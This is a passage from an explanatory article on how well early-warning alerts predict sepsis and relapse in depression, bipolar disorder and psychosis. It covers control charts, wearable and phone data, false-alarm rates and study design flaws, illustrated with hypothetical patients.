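The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience. In the per-stay analysis, researchers have to know when sepsis began before they can choose which score to use, and they ignore false alerts earlier in the same patient's stay. But 0.62 may be too pessimistic for hospitals that train the model locally, which Tuttle and colleagues did not do. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 when they judged individual predictions over 4 or 12 hours.

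Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts. In a simulation, an eight-hour silence greatly reduced their number. But when Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis often had an early false alert, and the mute then suppressed the later, correct one. A 28-day snooze on Nora's relapse alerts could suppress a correct alert in the same way.

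### What relapse alerts could borrow

A mental health service could copy the graded responses in NEWS2 almost directly. A score slightly above Nora's usual level might add two questions to her evening prompt. A higher score might lead to a call from a nurse within two days, and a very high one to a call from a psychiatrist the same day. Many false alarms are acceptable at the lowest level because two extra questions take little effort to answer. The service could also copy the rule for single measurements, so that two nights without sleep would prompt a call even if everything else looked normal.

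Developers could publish trigger rates as an efficiency curve or a table showing, for each threshold, how many alerts to expect per 100 patients each month and what share of relapses those alerts would catch. The clinic should keep counting alerts, because a lockdown, a phone update or the summer holidays could change the alert rate among patients whose health hasn't changed, much as the pandemic did with the sepsis alerts.

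External validation means testing a model on people whose data was not used to build it, ideally at another clinic. The same sepsis model needed thresholds from 14 to 37 across four health systems, so a clinic should also run a relapse model silently on its own patients before sending any alerts. A clinic with 300 patients and a base rate of 4% per four weeks would see 12 relapses in each period. It would need about eight months to reach the recommended minimum of 100, or longer if some patients relapsed more than once. If it counted only admissions and crisis referrals, at 0.7%, it would need nearly four years. Because validation would take this long, most clinics would have to pool their data.

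### Why relapse is harder to validate

There are no agreed vital signs for mood. Among the early warning scores whose development Gerry and colleagues reviewed, 88% include respiratory rate and 83% include heart rate. A resting pulse of 135 is worrying in almost any adult, but five hours of sleep may be an early warning sign for Nora and normal for a new parent. Personal thresholds like those of Adler and colleagues help with this, but they need weeks or months of data from when the person was well. Mental health units already use NEWS2, but to assess the risk of sepsis, according to Primary Care Notebook.

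Relapse is also a less certain outcome than death, which hospitals record reliably, if sometimes late. Relapse and sepsis each have several defensible definitions that produce different results, and some of these definitions depend on what clinicians do. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that an alert could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which would help the case meet the definition of sepsis and make the alert count as correct. They found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new model came into use, which is some reassurance. A mental health service could check its relapse rate in the same way, but at two or three recorded relapses a month, it would take years to notice a change.

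Data from daily life are far less regular than data from a ward. Every observation set in Smith and colleagues' study was complete because a nurse entered each reading at the bedside. Nora's phone records her steps only if she carries it, and her mood only if she answers the prompt. She might stop answering because she is well and bored with the questions, or because she is becoming manic and is preoccupied with other things. Discarding incomplete weeks, as many of the hospital researchers did with incomplete records, could remove the weeks just before a relapse. Gerry and colleagues recommend multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values based on the remaining data, but the standard version would underestimate Nora's risk if people tend to stop supplying data when they are ill. A service could instead call Nora after five days without data, though some calls will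 be false alarms caused by a broken phone.

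## How well alerts predict relapse in depression and bipolar disorder

Normal sleep and mood vary so much from person to person that many researchers compare each person with their own past. In one small group of people coming off antidepressants, charts that make this comparison flagged up to 82% of recurrences, mostly a month or more ahead. Charts have done much worse in bipolar disorder. In a study of 146 patients, more than nine in ten alerts were false.

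### The moving-average control chart

Factories use control charts to notice when a machine has drifted. *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes* (Smit, Schat and Ceulemans, 2022) gives the example of a machine that fills water bottles. The amount varies from bottle to bottle, so an engineer first measures this normal variation and then watches for readings outside it. For a person, the equivalent is a baseline of several weeks in good health. It gives an average score, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which is roughly how far a typical day's score lies from that average.

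The chart then tracks an exponentially weighted moving average, *z*, in which recent days count for more than older ones:

*z*(t) = λ*x*(t) + (1 − λ)*z*(t − 1)

Here *x*(t) is today's score, *z*(t − 1) is yesterday's moving average, and λ is the weight of today's score, between 0 and 1. The system sends an alert when *z* rises above an upper limit:

Upper limit = μ + Lσ√(λ ÷ (2 − λ))

A larger L puts the limit further from the person's average. (In the first couple of weeks the full formula gives a slightly tighter limit, because *z* has had less time to wander.)

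Suppose Nora rates her restlessness from 0 to 10 every evening, and her baseline has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 0.1 and L = 3, the alert limit is 3.69. A single score of 6 raises the smoothed score *z* only to 3.3, which doesn't trigger an alert. If her scores rise to 4.5 and stay there, *z* first exceeds the limit on the sixth reading, at 3.70, and triggers an alert. Without smoothing (λ = 1), the limit would be 6, and scores varying around 4.5 would take about 15 days on average to exceed it. Six readings take six days with an evening prompt but six weeks with a weekly questionnaire.

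Other settings give different delays and different numbers of false alarms:

| Setting | Upper limit | Alert after a lasting rise to 4.5 | Single-day score needed for an alert | Days above the limit in a well year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1, L = 3 | 3.69 | 6th reading | 9.9 | 0.5 |
| λ = 0.1, L = 2 | 3.46 | 4th reading | 7.6 | 8 |
| λ = 0.25, L = 3 | 4.13 | 5th reading | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| λ = 0.05, L = 3 | 3.48 | 8th reading | None on the scale | 0.5 |
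| λ = 0.1, L = 3, two days running | 3.69 | 7th reading | None on the scale | Under 0.5 |

The last row adds a persistence rule that requires *z* to stay above the limit for two days. A single score of 10 would lift *z* to 3.70, and an ordinary day would then bring it back to 3.63, so the rule prevents that alert but delays others by one day. A smaller λ also protects against single bad days and is better at detecting small, lasting changes, but it reacts more slowly to large ones.

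Researchers usually choose L by setting the average run length, which is the expected number of readings before a well person sets off a false alarm. According to Smit and colleagues, the traditional choice of 370 means about one false alarm a year for a patient scored daily. A nurse with 30 patients would get about 30 a year from a chart of restlessness, and charts of sleep and mood would add more. In one of their simulations, raising the average run length from 100 to 1,000 delayed the alert for a clear, lasting change by only three readings. The same increase would cut the nurse's false alarms from about 110 a year to 11. A three-day delay seems acceptable for that reduction, except in patients who become manic almost overnight.

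These calculations assume that each day's score is independent of the last. Moods carry over from day to day, so high scores cluster and push *z* further than the formula predicts. With λ = 0.1, L = 3 and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring days, *z* would be above the limit on about 12 days in a year when Nora is well, instead of half a day. Averaging several ratings from each day reduces the problem, but Nora gives only one.

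A poor baseline can cause similar problems. If her baseline month was unusually calm and gave a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1, about six times as many of her well days would be above the limit.

### Recurrence after stopping antidepressants

The most encouraging results come from a Dutch study of people who had recovered from depression and were stopping their medication. They answered questions on their phones five times a day for four months. *Recurrence of depression can be foreseen by monitoring mental states* (Snippe, Smit and colleagues, 2023) used control charts on the answers of 41 participants, of whom 22 had a recurrence and 19 stayed well. *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence* (Smit and Snippe, 2023) charted the same 41 people's answers to a single item, "I feel restless", which had looked promising in a pilot study.

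| Warning sign | Flagged among 22 with a recurrence | Flagged among 19 who stayed well | PPV in the study | PPV if 10% had a recurrence | False alerts per patient-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive negative thinking | 18 (82%) | 8 (42%) | 69% | 18% | 0.13 |
| Restlessness | 15 (68%) | 5 (26%) | 75% | 22% | 0.08 |
| Stress, irritation and restlessness combined | 10 (45%) | 2 (11%) | 83% | 32% | 0.03 |

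(The false alert rates assume three months of monitoring after a baseline month, and count only one false alert per person.)

Alerts based on negative thinking came before most recurrences but also flagged nearly half of the people who stayed well. The combined measure of stress, irritation and restlessness missed more than half of the recurrences but rarely gave false alarms. Restlessness rose before the recurrence in 14 of the 15 flagged cases, and at least a month before in 10 of them, which is enough time for a call, an appointment and a change of treatment.

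The PPVs are high partly because 54% of the participants had a recurrence. If patients had recurrences at the rate for Norwegian general practice, about 10% would have one in four months, and most alerts would be false even with the best of these measures.

The number of false alarms was also about what the settings would produce by chance. Smit and Snippe set their chart to give one false alarm every 318 days. At that rate, about a quarter of well people would have one within three months, or about 5 of 19, which is the number they found. The chart behaved as designed on real moods, which is reassuring. But the specificity of 74% applies only to three months of monitoring. Over a year, about two-thirds of well people would have at least one false alarm.

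An alert also counted as correct no matter how long before the recurrence it came. Under the 30-day prediction window that Adler and colleagues used for schizophrenia, the first alert in most of those 15 cases would have come too early and counted as a false alarm.

Predicting relapse would be harder in routine care than in this study. Smit and Snippe excluded 28 of the 69 people enrolled in the original project, including some who gave too few answers and some whose recurrence came before there were six weeks of data. Participants who completed at least 80% of the questionnaires were paid. Snippe and colleagues found that their results did not hold with fewer observations a day, so one prompt each evening might not be enough.

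Moods can also become more variable before a recurrence. *Monitoring emotional intensity and variability to forecast depression recurrence in real time* (Schreuder, Schat and colleagues, 2024) charted the standard deviation of each emotion as well as its average in the same 41 people. Rises in variability preceded only 23% to 36% of recurrences, but they occurred in at most 16% of those who stayed well. They seldom coincided with rises in the average, and for most emotions, monitoring both improved detection. A service could respond to a rise in the average by asking more questions and to a rise in variability by phoning the person. But all three analyses draw on the same 22 recurrences, so they don't independently confirm one another, and the same signs may not appear in people who stay on their medication.

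### Control charts in bipolar disorder

Vazquez-Montes, Stevens and colleagues (2018), in *Control charts for monitoring mood stability as a predictor of severe episodes*, tested control charts on weekly questionnaires from 146 people with bipolar disorder. Their main chart plotted the raw scores and gave an alert for any of five patterns, such as six rises in a row. They counted an alert as correct if a severe episode followed within four weeks.

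| | Mania | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 53 | 67 |
| Episodes with an alert in the previous four weeks | 16 (30%) | 22 (33%) |
| Alerts | 439 | 395 |
| Correct alerts | 29 (7%) | 34 (9%) |
| Median time from first alert to episode | 1 week | 0 weeks |

A service would have had to follow up 834 alerts to get advance warning of 38 episodes, or about 22 per episode. Vazquez-Montes and colleagues argue that this may be worthwhile because severe episodes do so much harm. A PPV of 7% is high enough if a correct alert is worth at least 13 false alarms, which many patients might accept. But the median lead time was a week or less, so many correct alerts would come too late for much beyond a phone call, which would make them less valuable. A more sensitive chart, which tracked week-to-week changes, warned of 57% of depressive episodes, but only 3% of its 3,790 alerts were correct.

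Limits based on each person's own baseline did no better than one set of limits for everyone. For depression, sensitivity was 18% with personal limits and 33% with general ones. The personal baselines used eight weekly scores, which are very few for estimating anyone's normal variation, but a 20-week baseline didn't clearly help.

A German study, BipoSense, collected much richer data, following about 30 patients for a year with phone sensors, an evening diary and an interview every two weeks. *Predicting depressive and manic episodes in patients with bipolar disorder* (Ludwig, Bittendorf and colleagues, 2025) applied moving-average charts to the sensor data. Patients' own mood ratings were better than the sensors at identifying a current episode, but neither was much good at identifying the weeks before one. Personal limits again did no better than standard cut-offs.

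Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis*, used location data to measure how many places each patient visited in a day, how often they moved between places and how long they typically spent at each. The theory was that people stay at home when depressed and go from place to place when manic. The data covered 10,213 days and 46 episodes in 28 patients. No measure reached a sensitivity of 50% with a specificity of 95%, even after the team searched for the best chart settings (λ and L) on the same data. That search should have made the charts look better than they were, so the negative result is fairly convincing.

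The target was also not very demanding. A chart that just met it would have warned of 23 episodes and given about 390 false-alarm days, or about 17 per episode detected.

Charts may improve if they account for events in a person's life, so that the effects of a work deadline are not mistaken for the start of mania. *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context* proposes two methods for doing this, but tests them only on simulated data and on one man who relapsed while reducing his antidepressants.

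### Critical slowing down

A control chart detects a change in the average. Another approach looks for a loss of stability before the average has moved. Some complex systems, including climates and animal populations, recover more slowly from small disturbances as a sudden shift approaches, which is called critical slowing down. If mood behaves the same way, a lunchtime quarrel that Nora usually gets over by the evening would still bother her the next day when she is close to an episode. The variance of her mood should then rise, and so should its autocorrelation, which is how well one reading predicts the next. This approach uses autocorrelation, which causes false alarms in a control chart, as a warning signal.

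Bos, Schreuder and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder*, looked for these signals in 20 patients who had each had at least two episodes in the previous year. Five times a day for four months, the patients rated 17 feelings and symptoms, such as worry and racing thoughts. For each one, the researchers removed slow trends, then calculated the autocorrelation and standard deviation in a two-week window that moved forward one reading at a time. They defined a transition as a jump of at least six points in a weekly mania or depression score, and counted a significant rise in either measure over the last two weeks before a transition as a signal.

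Eleven patients had 15 transitions, and at least one signal preceded each. But signals were nearly as common in patients who stayed stable, who averaged 4.3 rises in autocorrelation, compared with 4.5 before depression and 5.6 before mania. Stable patients also had more rises in standard deviation (5.3) than patients about to become depressed (2.8).

On average, a rise in autocorrelation raised the probability of a depressive transition from 36% to 46% and of a manic one from 32% to 48%. A signal of that strength would raise a 4% risk to between 6% and 8%, so it is about as informative as an alert from System A. The absence of a signal did not mean a patient was safe. Patients with two transitions often had different signals before each, so it is hard to learn a person's warning pattern from their last episode.

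Four of the 34 signals that Bos and colleagues tested, including a rise in the autocorrelation of "full of ideas", never appeared in stable patients and so had a PPV of 100%. But the study had only seven stable patients, and given how common signals were in those patients, about three of the 34 would have been absent from all seven by chance. Only two of the four held up when Bos and colleagues used a different method to remove trends from the data.

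Some of the false alarms may have occurred when a patient became unstable and then recovered without relapsing. Some of the missed episodes may have begun with a shock, such as a bereavement, in which case the theory doesn't predict warning signs. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the theory difficult to prove wrong.

Later studies are no more encouraging. In *Limited evidence of autocorrelation signaling upcoming affective episodes*, Ludwig, Reinhard and colleagues (2024) used the BipoSense diaries, which covered 49 episodes in 29 patients. Autocorrelation did not predict depression, but patients' mood ratings fell in the two weeks before it. Autocorrelation was high mainly during depression itself, and it fell in the week before mania. In *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal*, Smit, Helmich and colleagues (2025) followed 37 people stopping antidepressants.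 Warning signals were more common before a recurrence than in people who stayed well, but they preceded only about a third of recurrences. For now, a service would do better to ask people to rate their mood and track the average.

### Machine learning with wearables and phones

Machine-learning studies report much higher accuracy. In *Mood Prediction of Patients With Mood Disorders by Machine Learning*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2019) collected data on sleep, activity, light exposure and heart rate for about two years from 55 patients in Korea, 37 of whom had bipolar disorder. Their model estimated mood with 65% accuracy, according to *Digital Phenotyping for Monitoring Mental Disorders*. It was better at classifying episodes. For patients with bipolar II disorder, whose highs are hypomanic rather than fully manic, *Digital Phenotyping in Bipolar Disorder* reports an accuracy of 74% and an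 AUROC of 0.87 for depressive episodes, and 88% and 0.95 for hypomanic ones.

Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct, so it depends heavily on how common well days are. In *Digital phenotyping*, an early report on BipoSense, Ebner-Priemer, Mühlbauer and colleagues (2020) counted 9,509 well days out of 10,587, so calling every day well would have been 90% accurate. An accuracy of 74% or 88% therefore means little without the number of days patients spent in each state.

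A larger 2024 study by Lim and colleagues, from the same Korean research programme, used 36 measures of sleep and daily rhythm from 111 patients' wristbands. The AUROCs for predicting an episode the next day were 0.80 for depression, 0.95 for hypomania and 0.98 for mania. The most useful measure was a shift in the body clock, with a later shift linked to depression and an earlier one to mania.

None of these figures gives the number of false alarms. As a rough guide, suppose risk scores follow a bell curve on both well and ill days, with the same spread. At a daily specificity of 95%, or 1.4 false alerts per patient-month, a model with an AUROC of 0.80 would flag about a third of depressed days, and one with an AUROC of 0.98 would flag about 90% of manic days.

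Other researchers have looked for changes that come before an episode. *The Dynamics of Mood in Bipolar Disorder* describes an algorithm that flagged shifts in wrist movement about 11 days before depression and 16 days before hypomania. In a study that Kutcher and colleagues cite, the earliest sign of hypomania was variable sleep within the night, which appeared a median of three days beforehand. These lead times are useful only alongside a count of similar shifts that no episode followed.

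### How study design hides false alarms

*Predicting relapse or recurrence of depression* (2022) reviewed 12 studies of statistical prediction models and rated 11 at high risk of bias. None of the 12 examined whether using the model would do more good than harm. Several design choices can make false alarms seem rarer than they would be in a clinic.

Researchers sometimes balance their test data so that half of the cases are relapses. This doesn't change sensitivity or specificity, but it raises PPV. System B's PPV would rise from 25% to 89%, and System A's from 7.7% to 67%. A study's data can also be nearly balanced unintentionally, as in the antidepressant study.

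Test results can also mislead when the same person's data is in both the training set and the test set. Suppose Nora spends a manic fortnight at her sister's house, and a researcher randomly assigns each day to training or testing. If Monday and Wednesday are in the training set, the model can classify Tuesday correctly from her address or from other patterns specific to her. It may still be unable to predict her next episode or another patient's. A fair test would hold out whole people, or train on each person's earlier months and test on later ones.

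Choosing the threshold after seeing the results also makes a model look more accurate than it is, because the best of many settings will partly fit chance patterns in one small sample. Smit and Snippe avoided much of this problem by publishing their analysis plan in advance. Even careful studies may use information that a live system wouldn't have. In seven cases, Guth and colleagues had too few well days at the start of the study, so they took the baseline from a later period and applied it to the earlier data.

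Small samples of relapses make all of these problems worse. Ortiz and Mulsant call for studies large and long enough to produce sufficient relapses. The antidepressant study recorded 22 relapses, Bos and colleagues recorded 15 transitions, and Guth and colleagues recorded 46 episodes, all well short of the 100 events recommended for testing a model.

The hardest flaw to spot is presenting detection of a current episode as prediction of a new one. The BipoSense patients in the early report were ill on 1,078 days, across 39 episodes. A rule that each day will be the same as the day before would be wrong only on the first day of each episode and the first day after it. It would have a sensitivity of 96%, a specificity of 99.6% and an AUROC of 0.98, yet miss the start of every episode. The Korean model used sleep data rather than this rule, but mania changes sleep, so a model can score well on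 the following day's state largely by detecting that a person is already manic. Only the Korean model's results for the first day of each episode would show whether it can predict new ones.

Uncertain onset dates make it even harder to distinguish predicting an episode from detecting one that has already begun. In *Ensemble Approach to Combining Episode Prediction Models*, clinicians dated the onset of episodes at assessments three months apart. Guth and colleagues point out that an error of only three days in recalling an onset can make detection look like prediction.

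Rhythms, a commercial American system, estimates the risk of relapse from phone data. *The Trifecta of Industry, Academic, and Health System Partnership* (Epperson, Davis and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which Rhythms predicted a relapse of depression seven days before the patient reported it, with 90% accuracy. Some of the paper's authors work for the company behind Rhythms. In their own study, relapse means a score above 10 on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about symptoms over the previous two weeks. If the earlier research used the same measure, a warning seven days before a high score could have come when the patient was already depressed. Even if sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, weekly checks would have a PPV of about 5% at the recurrence rate in Norwegian general practice.

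Detecting a current episode can still be valuable. Vazquez-Montes and colleagues note that mood episodes usually last longer than a week, so weekly questionnaires could detect episodes that no alert predicted. For someone like Nora, who may not realise that she is becoming manic, a call on the third day of an episode could bring treatment weeks earlier than her next appointment would. A service that uses alerts this way should measure how soon after onset they arrive and count the false alarms among people who are well.

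## How well alerts predict relapse in psychosis

Researchers have tested relapse alerts in psychosis since the 1980s, longer than in any other mental illness. The results also matter for depression and bipolar disorder, because low mood, anxiety and poor sleep are among the early warning signs of psychosis. Symptom questionnaires have typically predicted 60% to 70% of relapses, but have also flagged 20% to 35% of the people who stayed well. Phones and smartwatches have not clearly done better.

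### Three reviews of the evidence

People with psychosis and their relatives often recall changes such as anxiety, insomnia, poor concentration and mild psychotic experiences in the two to three weeks before a relapse. *Assessing early signs of relapse in psychosis* (Eisner, Drake and Barrowclough, 2013) reviewed 11 studies that looked for such signs as they happened, usually with a weekly, fortnightly or monthly checklist.

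A decade later, *Systematic review of early warning signs of relapse and behavioural antecedents* (Gleeson, McGuckian and colleagues, 2024) covered 72 studies with 6,903 participants. Forty of the studies tracked small changes in symptoms, mostly over hours or days, and did not try to predict relapse. The pooled sensitivity and specificity come from only seven results, some of them from the same study, so they are less reliable than the review's size suggests.

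Ghelfi, Healy and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Detect Psychosis Relapse*, found 10 studies of AI models. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.78, and seven of the 10 studies used data from just two groups of patients.

| Review | Evidence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisner and colleagues | 11 studies, mostly of checklists | Median 61% (range 10% to 80%) | Median 81% (range 38% to 100%) |
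| Gleeson and colleagues | Seven pooled results | 71% (95% interval 64% to 77%) | 64% (95% interval 47% to 78%) |
| Ghelfi and colleagues | 10 studies of AI models, not pooled | 25% to 77% | 71% to 88% |

(The abstract of the AI review gives a range of 6% to 88% for "specificity (or precision)". Precision is another name for PPV, and the 6% is a PPV.)

These rows don't show a trend. Sensitivity is 10 points higher in the second row than in the first, and specificity is 17 points lower, which is roughly what a lower threshold would do to the same checklist. An alert would multiply the odds of relapse by 3.2 with the 2013 medians and by only 2.0 with the later pooled figures. That drop doesn't show that alerts got worse, because the two reviews include several of the same studies and combine results differently. A median gives a study of 19 people the same weight as a study of 339, while pooling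 gives more weight to precise results.

The studies differ too much for a simple comparison. The 26 papers that Eisner and colleagues discuss, including treatment trials, use at least 15 definitions of relapse. Some researchers chose their threshold after seeing the results. How often they checked for warning signs also mattered. Eisner and colleagues estimate that if signs appear only two or three weeks before a relapse, a monthly checklist would catch a quarter to a half of these episodes too late to help.

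The choice of signs may matter more. In Jørgensen's Danish study of 60 patients, a scale covering both mood and psychotic experiences had 74% sensitivity and 79% specificity, while a rating of general symptoms without the psychotic ones had 26% sensitivity and 85% specificity. Other checklists limited to signs such as low mood and tension also tended to miss more relapses. Even the most familiar signs are inconsistent, as Gleeson and colleagues found that poor sleep came before worse paranoia in four studies, but anxiety did so in only one of the four that tested it.

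Some of the false alarms were probably useful. In three of the older studies, some or all patients received extra medication when warning signs appeared, which may have prevented relapses. Ghelfi and colleagues describe a study of Facebook posts in which researchers checked the false alarms against medical records and found that many coincided with real deterioration. But that study's PPV of 66% would not apply in a clinic, because its figures imply that about 60% of the test cases were relapses.

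Looking for warning signs may also do harm. Eisner and colleagues suggest that monitoring could make some people watch too closely for small changes in their mental state. In one study that Gleeson and colleagues reviewed, fear of relapse predicted relapse. This gives some support to patients' worry that a false alarm could cause a relapse, but people may be afraid because they can already feel themselves becoming ill.

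### Why a figure per person can't be used per week

The pooled sensitivity and specificity are almost identical to those of System A, the hypothetical low-threshold system with a PPV of 7.7%. But System A's figures describe four-week windows, while many of the psychosis studies scored each person once, over months or years. For example, in a 1989 British study that followed people for up to nine months, a checklist predicted 5 of 8 relapses and flagged 2 of the 11 people who stayed well. One more missed relapse would have cut its sensitivity from 63% to 50%.

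Suppose a study follows people for a year and reports a specificity of 64% per person, so 36% of those who stayed well had at least one false alarm during the year. If the risk was the same every week and the weeks were independent, each week had a 0.9% chance of a false alarm, which is a weekly specificity of 99.1%. A service that mistook 64% for the weekly figure would expect false alarms in 36% of the weeks when people were well.

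| How a service reads "64% specificity" | False alarms per well patient per year | For 30 well patients |
|---|---|---|
| Per person, over a year | 0.4 | 13 |
| Per person, per week | 19 | 562 |

Sensitivity per person can mislead too. If an alert at any time in the year counts as a warning, a system that sent random alerts at the same weekly rate would appear to predict 36% of relapses.

Week-by-week results look much worse. Ghelfi and colleagues describe a model by Lamichhane and colleagues that estimated risk weekly. It used data from CrossCheck, the New York phone study that Adler and colleagues also used. The model had a sensitivity of 77% and a PPV of 6%, or about 16 false alarms for each correct alert. Combining it with a second method reduced sensitivity to 56% but raised PPV to 10%, or nine false alarms for each correct alert.

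If one correct alert is worth 20 false alarms, the combined version is the better choice. For every 100 weeks it should have flagged, it would give 56 correct alerts and about 500 false ones, for a net value of about 31 correct alerts. The more sensitive version would give 77 correct alerts and about 1,200 false ones, for a net value of about 17.

Adler and colleagues scored each day separately. Their best model had a median sensitivity of 25% and a median specificity of 88%. At that specificity, a patient who stayed well would have about 44 days with false alarms a year. With 3.6% of days falling in the month before a relapse, roughly 7% of daily alerts would be correct.

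### What happens if every anomaly sends an alert

Adler and colleagues used anomaly detection, which suits relapse prediction because it needs few examples of relapse to learn from. However, it flags any unusual day, whatever the cause.

*Relapse prediction in schizophrenia through digital phenotyping* (2018) was an early test in which 17 patients at a Boston clinic ran an app on their own phones for up to three months. The app recorded where they went and how they used their phones to keep in touch with others. Five patients relapsed, and anomalies in these data were 71% more frequent in the two weeks before a relapse than at other times. However, if 2% of fortnights end in relapse, a single anomaly raises the probability only to about 3.4%.

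Henson and colleagues expanded the method to six kinds of data: survey answers, movement, calls and texts, screen time, sleep, and performance on a short attention game. Movement had 15 measures, including time at home and distance travelled. The software worked out what was normal for each person and gave each kind of data a daily *p* value, the probability of a reading at least that unusual on an ordinary day. It counted any value below 0.05 as an anomaly.

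By design, that cut-off flags about one ordinary day in 20, or 1.5 days a month for each kind of data. Anomalies in movement and in calls and texts occurred at about that rate, so most single anomalies probably reflected the unusual days that anyone has.

Across 90 people, the software found 1,006 anomalies, or about 37 for each person who relapsed. At the same rate, a nurse with 30 patients would get about 1,060 a year, or 20 a week. If each one led to a half-hour call, she would spend ten hours a week on them.

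Henson and colleagues instead counted only days with anomalies in two kinds of data, which reduced the total to about 84 days. At the patients' rate, the nurse would get about 77 alerts a year. This requirement is an easy way to reduce false alarms, and it still flagged 89% of the people who relapsed.

It is less clear whether those alerts came in time. Some relapses had no exact date, because they showed up as a change in a symptom score over months. Most of the people who relapsed (23) met the loosest criterion, a flare-up or increase in care that a clinician had noted. The software also seems to have calculated each person's normal behaviour from the same record it searched for anomalies, which a live system could not do.

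In the later study by Cohen and colleagues, anomalies were 2.12 times as frequent in the month before a relapse as at other times, but 2.78 times as frequent when the researchers included the month after it. Anomalies must therefore have been more common after the relapse than before it, so the method may be better at detecting current illness than at predicting a relapse.

### Smartwatches and uncertainty

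The e-Prevention project in Athens gave smartwatches to people with psychotic disorders. *Uncertainty-Driven Anomaly Detection for Psychotic Relapse Using Smartwatches* (Tsalkitzis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) used data from eight patients, all of whom relapsed at least once while wearing the watch. The researchers trained two models on days when the patients were well, then tested them on both well days and relapse days.

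Suppose that Tom, a 29-year-old with schizophrenia, wears one of these watches. The first model uses two hours of data on his movement, steps and heartbeat to predict five heart measures for the next five minutes. Five small neural networks, each trained on a slightly different sample, make this prediction separately. Their predictions should vary more when Tom's data are unlike what was common in the training data, and the model uses this variance as its measure of uncertainty.

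The model averages this uncertainty over the day and compares it with Tom's healthy days:

Anomaly score = (today's uncertainty − healthy average) ÷ (healthy maximum − healthy minimum)

If a patient's uncertainty on healthy days averages 0.35 and ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, a day with an uncertainty of 0.55 scores 0.5. The second model is similar but estimates the time of day from the watch's signals and also learns when the patient falls asleep and wakes. If the signals from an afternoon resemble those from the middle of the night, the model's networks should produce different estimates.

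The networks could also disagree because Tom had flu, took a long flight or wore the strap loosely, and they might still agree during a relapse that barely changed his heartbeat or sleep.

On the test data, the first model had an AUROC of 0.516 and the second 0.505, barely better than chance. Three ways of combining the models gave values from 0.501 to 0.510. All of these are too low for clinical use. Tsalkitzis and colleagues report an improvement of about 8% over the winner of an earlier competition on the same data, but this refers to the average of the AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which rose from 0.504 to 0.584. The precision-recall curve shows the PPV at each level of sensitivity, and the area under it depends on how common relapse days are in the test data.

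Tsalkitzis and colleagues set the relapse threshold at −0.1 for the first model and −0.2 for the second. Tom's average healthy day scores zero, which is above both thresholds, so either model would label it a relapse.

One way to combine the two models is to use the higher score, so that either model can trigger an alert. Another is to use the lower score, so that an alert requires a high score from both. Using the higher score should favour sensitivity and using the lower should favour specificity, as with the choice between single and paired anomalies in phone data. The choice makes little difference here because both models perform close to chance.

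Earlier e-Prevention studies reported better results. Ghelfi and colleagues list AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.78 from 10 patients. A third study, of seven patients, reported a sensitivity of 99% and a PPV of 98%, which fell to 85% and 76% in 30 other people. With so few patients, results can depend heavily on who took part and which days the researchers held back for testing. The 2026 result is a good reason not to rely on the earlier, higher figures until someone replicates them in a larger group.

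### When the data stop

Tom's watch sends nothing from Thursday to Saturday. He may have stopped looking after himself, or he may have lost the charging cable.

The practice of treating a patient's silence as a warning sign predates smartwatches. A 2002 study of 20 patients by Tait and colleagues, which Eisner and colleagues include, counted an unreturned questionnaire as an early sign. Its system had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 44%, but there were only four relapses and the system also counted other signs, so it is impossible to tell how much the missing questionnaires contributed.

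Software can easily hide gaps in phone data. When a phone recorded nothing for an hour, Adler and colleagues filled in most measures with the person's average for that time of day and assumed that the person had not moved. This kept the model from treating every dead battery as unusual behaviour, but it could also have made three days of withdrawal look ordinary. Because a person who stops using their phone may be withdrawing from other people, Adler and colleagues also gave the model, as an input, the amount of each hour's data that was filled in.

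Cohen and colleagues included the amount of missing data among the signals their software searched for anomalies. Participants' phones supplied 57% of the expected sensor data, and participants completed 29% of the expected surveys. Patients who relapsed supplied slightly more sensor data than patients who didn't (59% against 56%) and more survey data (33% against 27%). These are averages over the whole study, so they could hide a drop just before relapse, but they don't support treating a patient who often sends little data as high-risk. Gleeson and colleagues also list a study in which data quality did not predict worse psychotic symptoms.

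A change from a person's usual pattern might be more informative. Suppose 2% of fortnights end in relapse, and two-day gaps occur in 30% of those fortnights and 10% of the others. In 1,000 fortnights, 6 gaps would come before a relapse and 98 would not. A gap would triple the odds of relapse, yet 94% of calls about gaps would be false alarms.

The service could make that tolerable by first sending Tom an automatic message asking whether his watch is working, and having a nurse call only if he doesn't reply within a day. Battery data would help too. The phone app in *Characterizing the clinical relevance of digital phenotyping data quality*, a study of 16 outpatients with schizophrenia, recorded when the phone was charging. If Tom's phone was running low when it stopped sending data, the battery probably went flat, but if it was fully charged when the location data stopped, he may have turned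 off location tracking himself.

He could have good reasons for that, since some people with psychosis find location tracking intrusive even when they are well. But suspicion is one of the more consistent warning signs of relapse, and a person who is becoming paranoid may well suspect the watch first. A call asking why he took it off could confirm his fear that someone is watching him. While Tom is well, the service should agree with him on what it will do when the data stop and who will call him.

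## Trials that sent relapse alerts to clinicians and patients

An alert helps a patient only if someone responds to it and the response works. Randomised trials can test this whole sequence, from the first worrying questionnaire answer to the number of relapses. Four Danish trials in bipolar disorder and two trials of a Czech system for schizophrenia found no overall benefit. A smaller trial in Scotland and Australia, in which clinicians checked each alert with the patient before involving the care team, had more encouraging results, but it was designed mainly to find out whether a larger trial would be practical.

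### Monitoring in bipolar disorder

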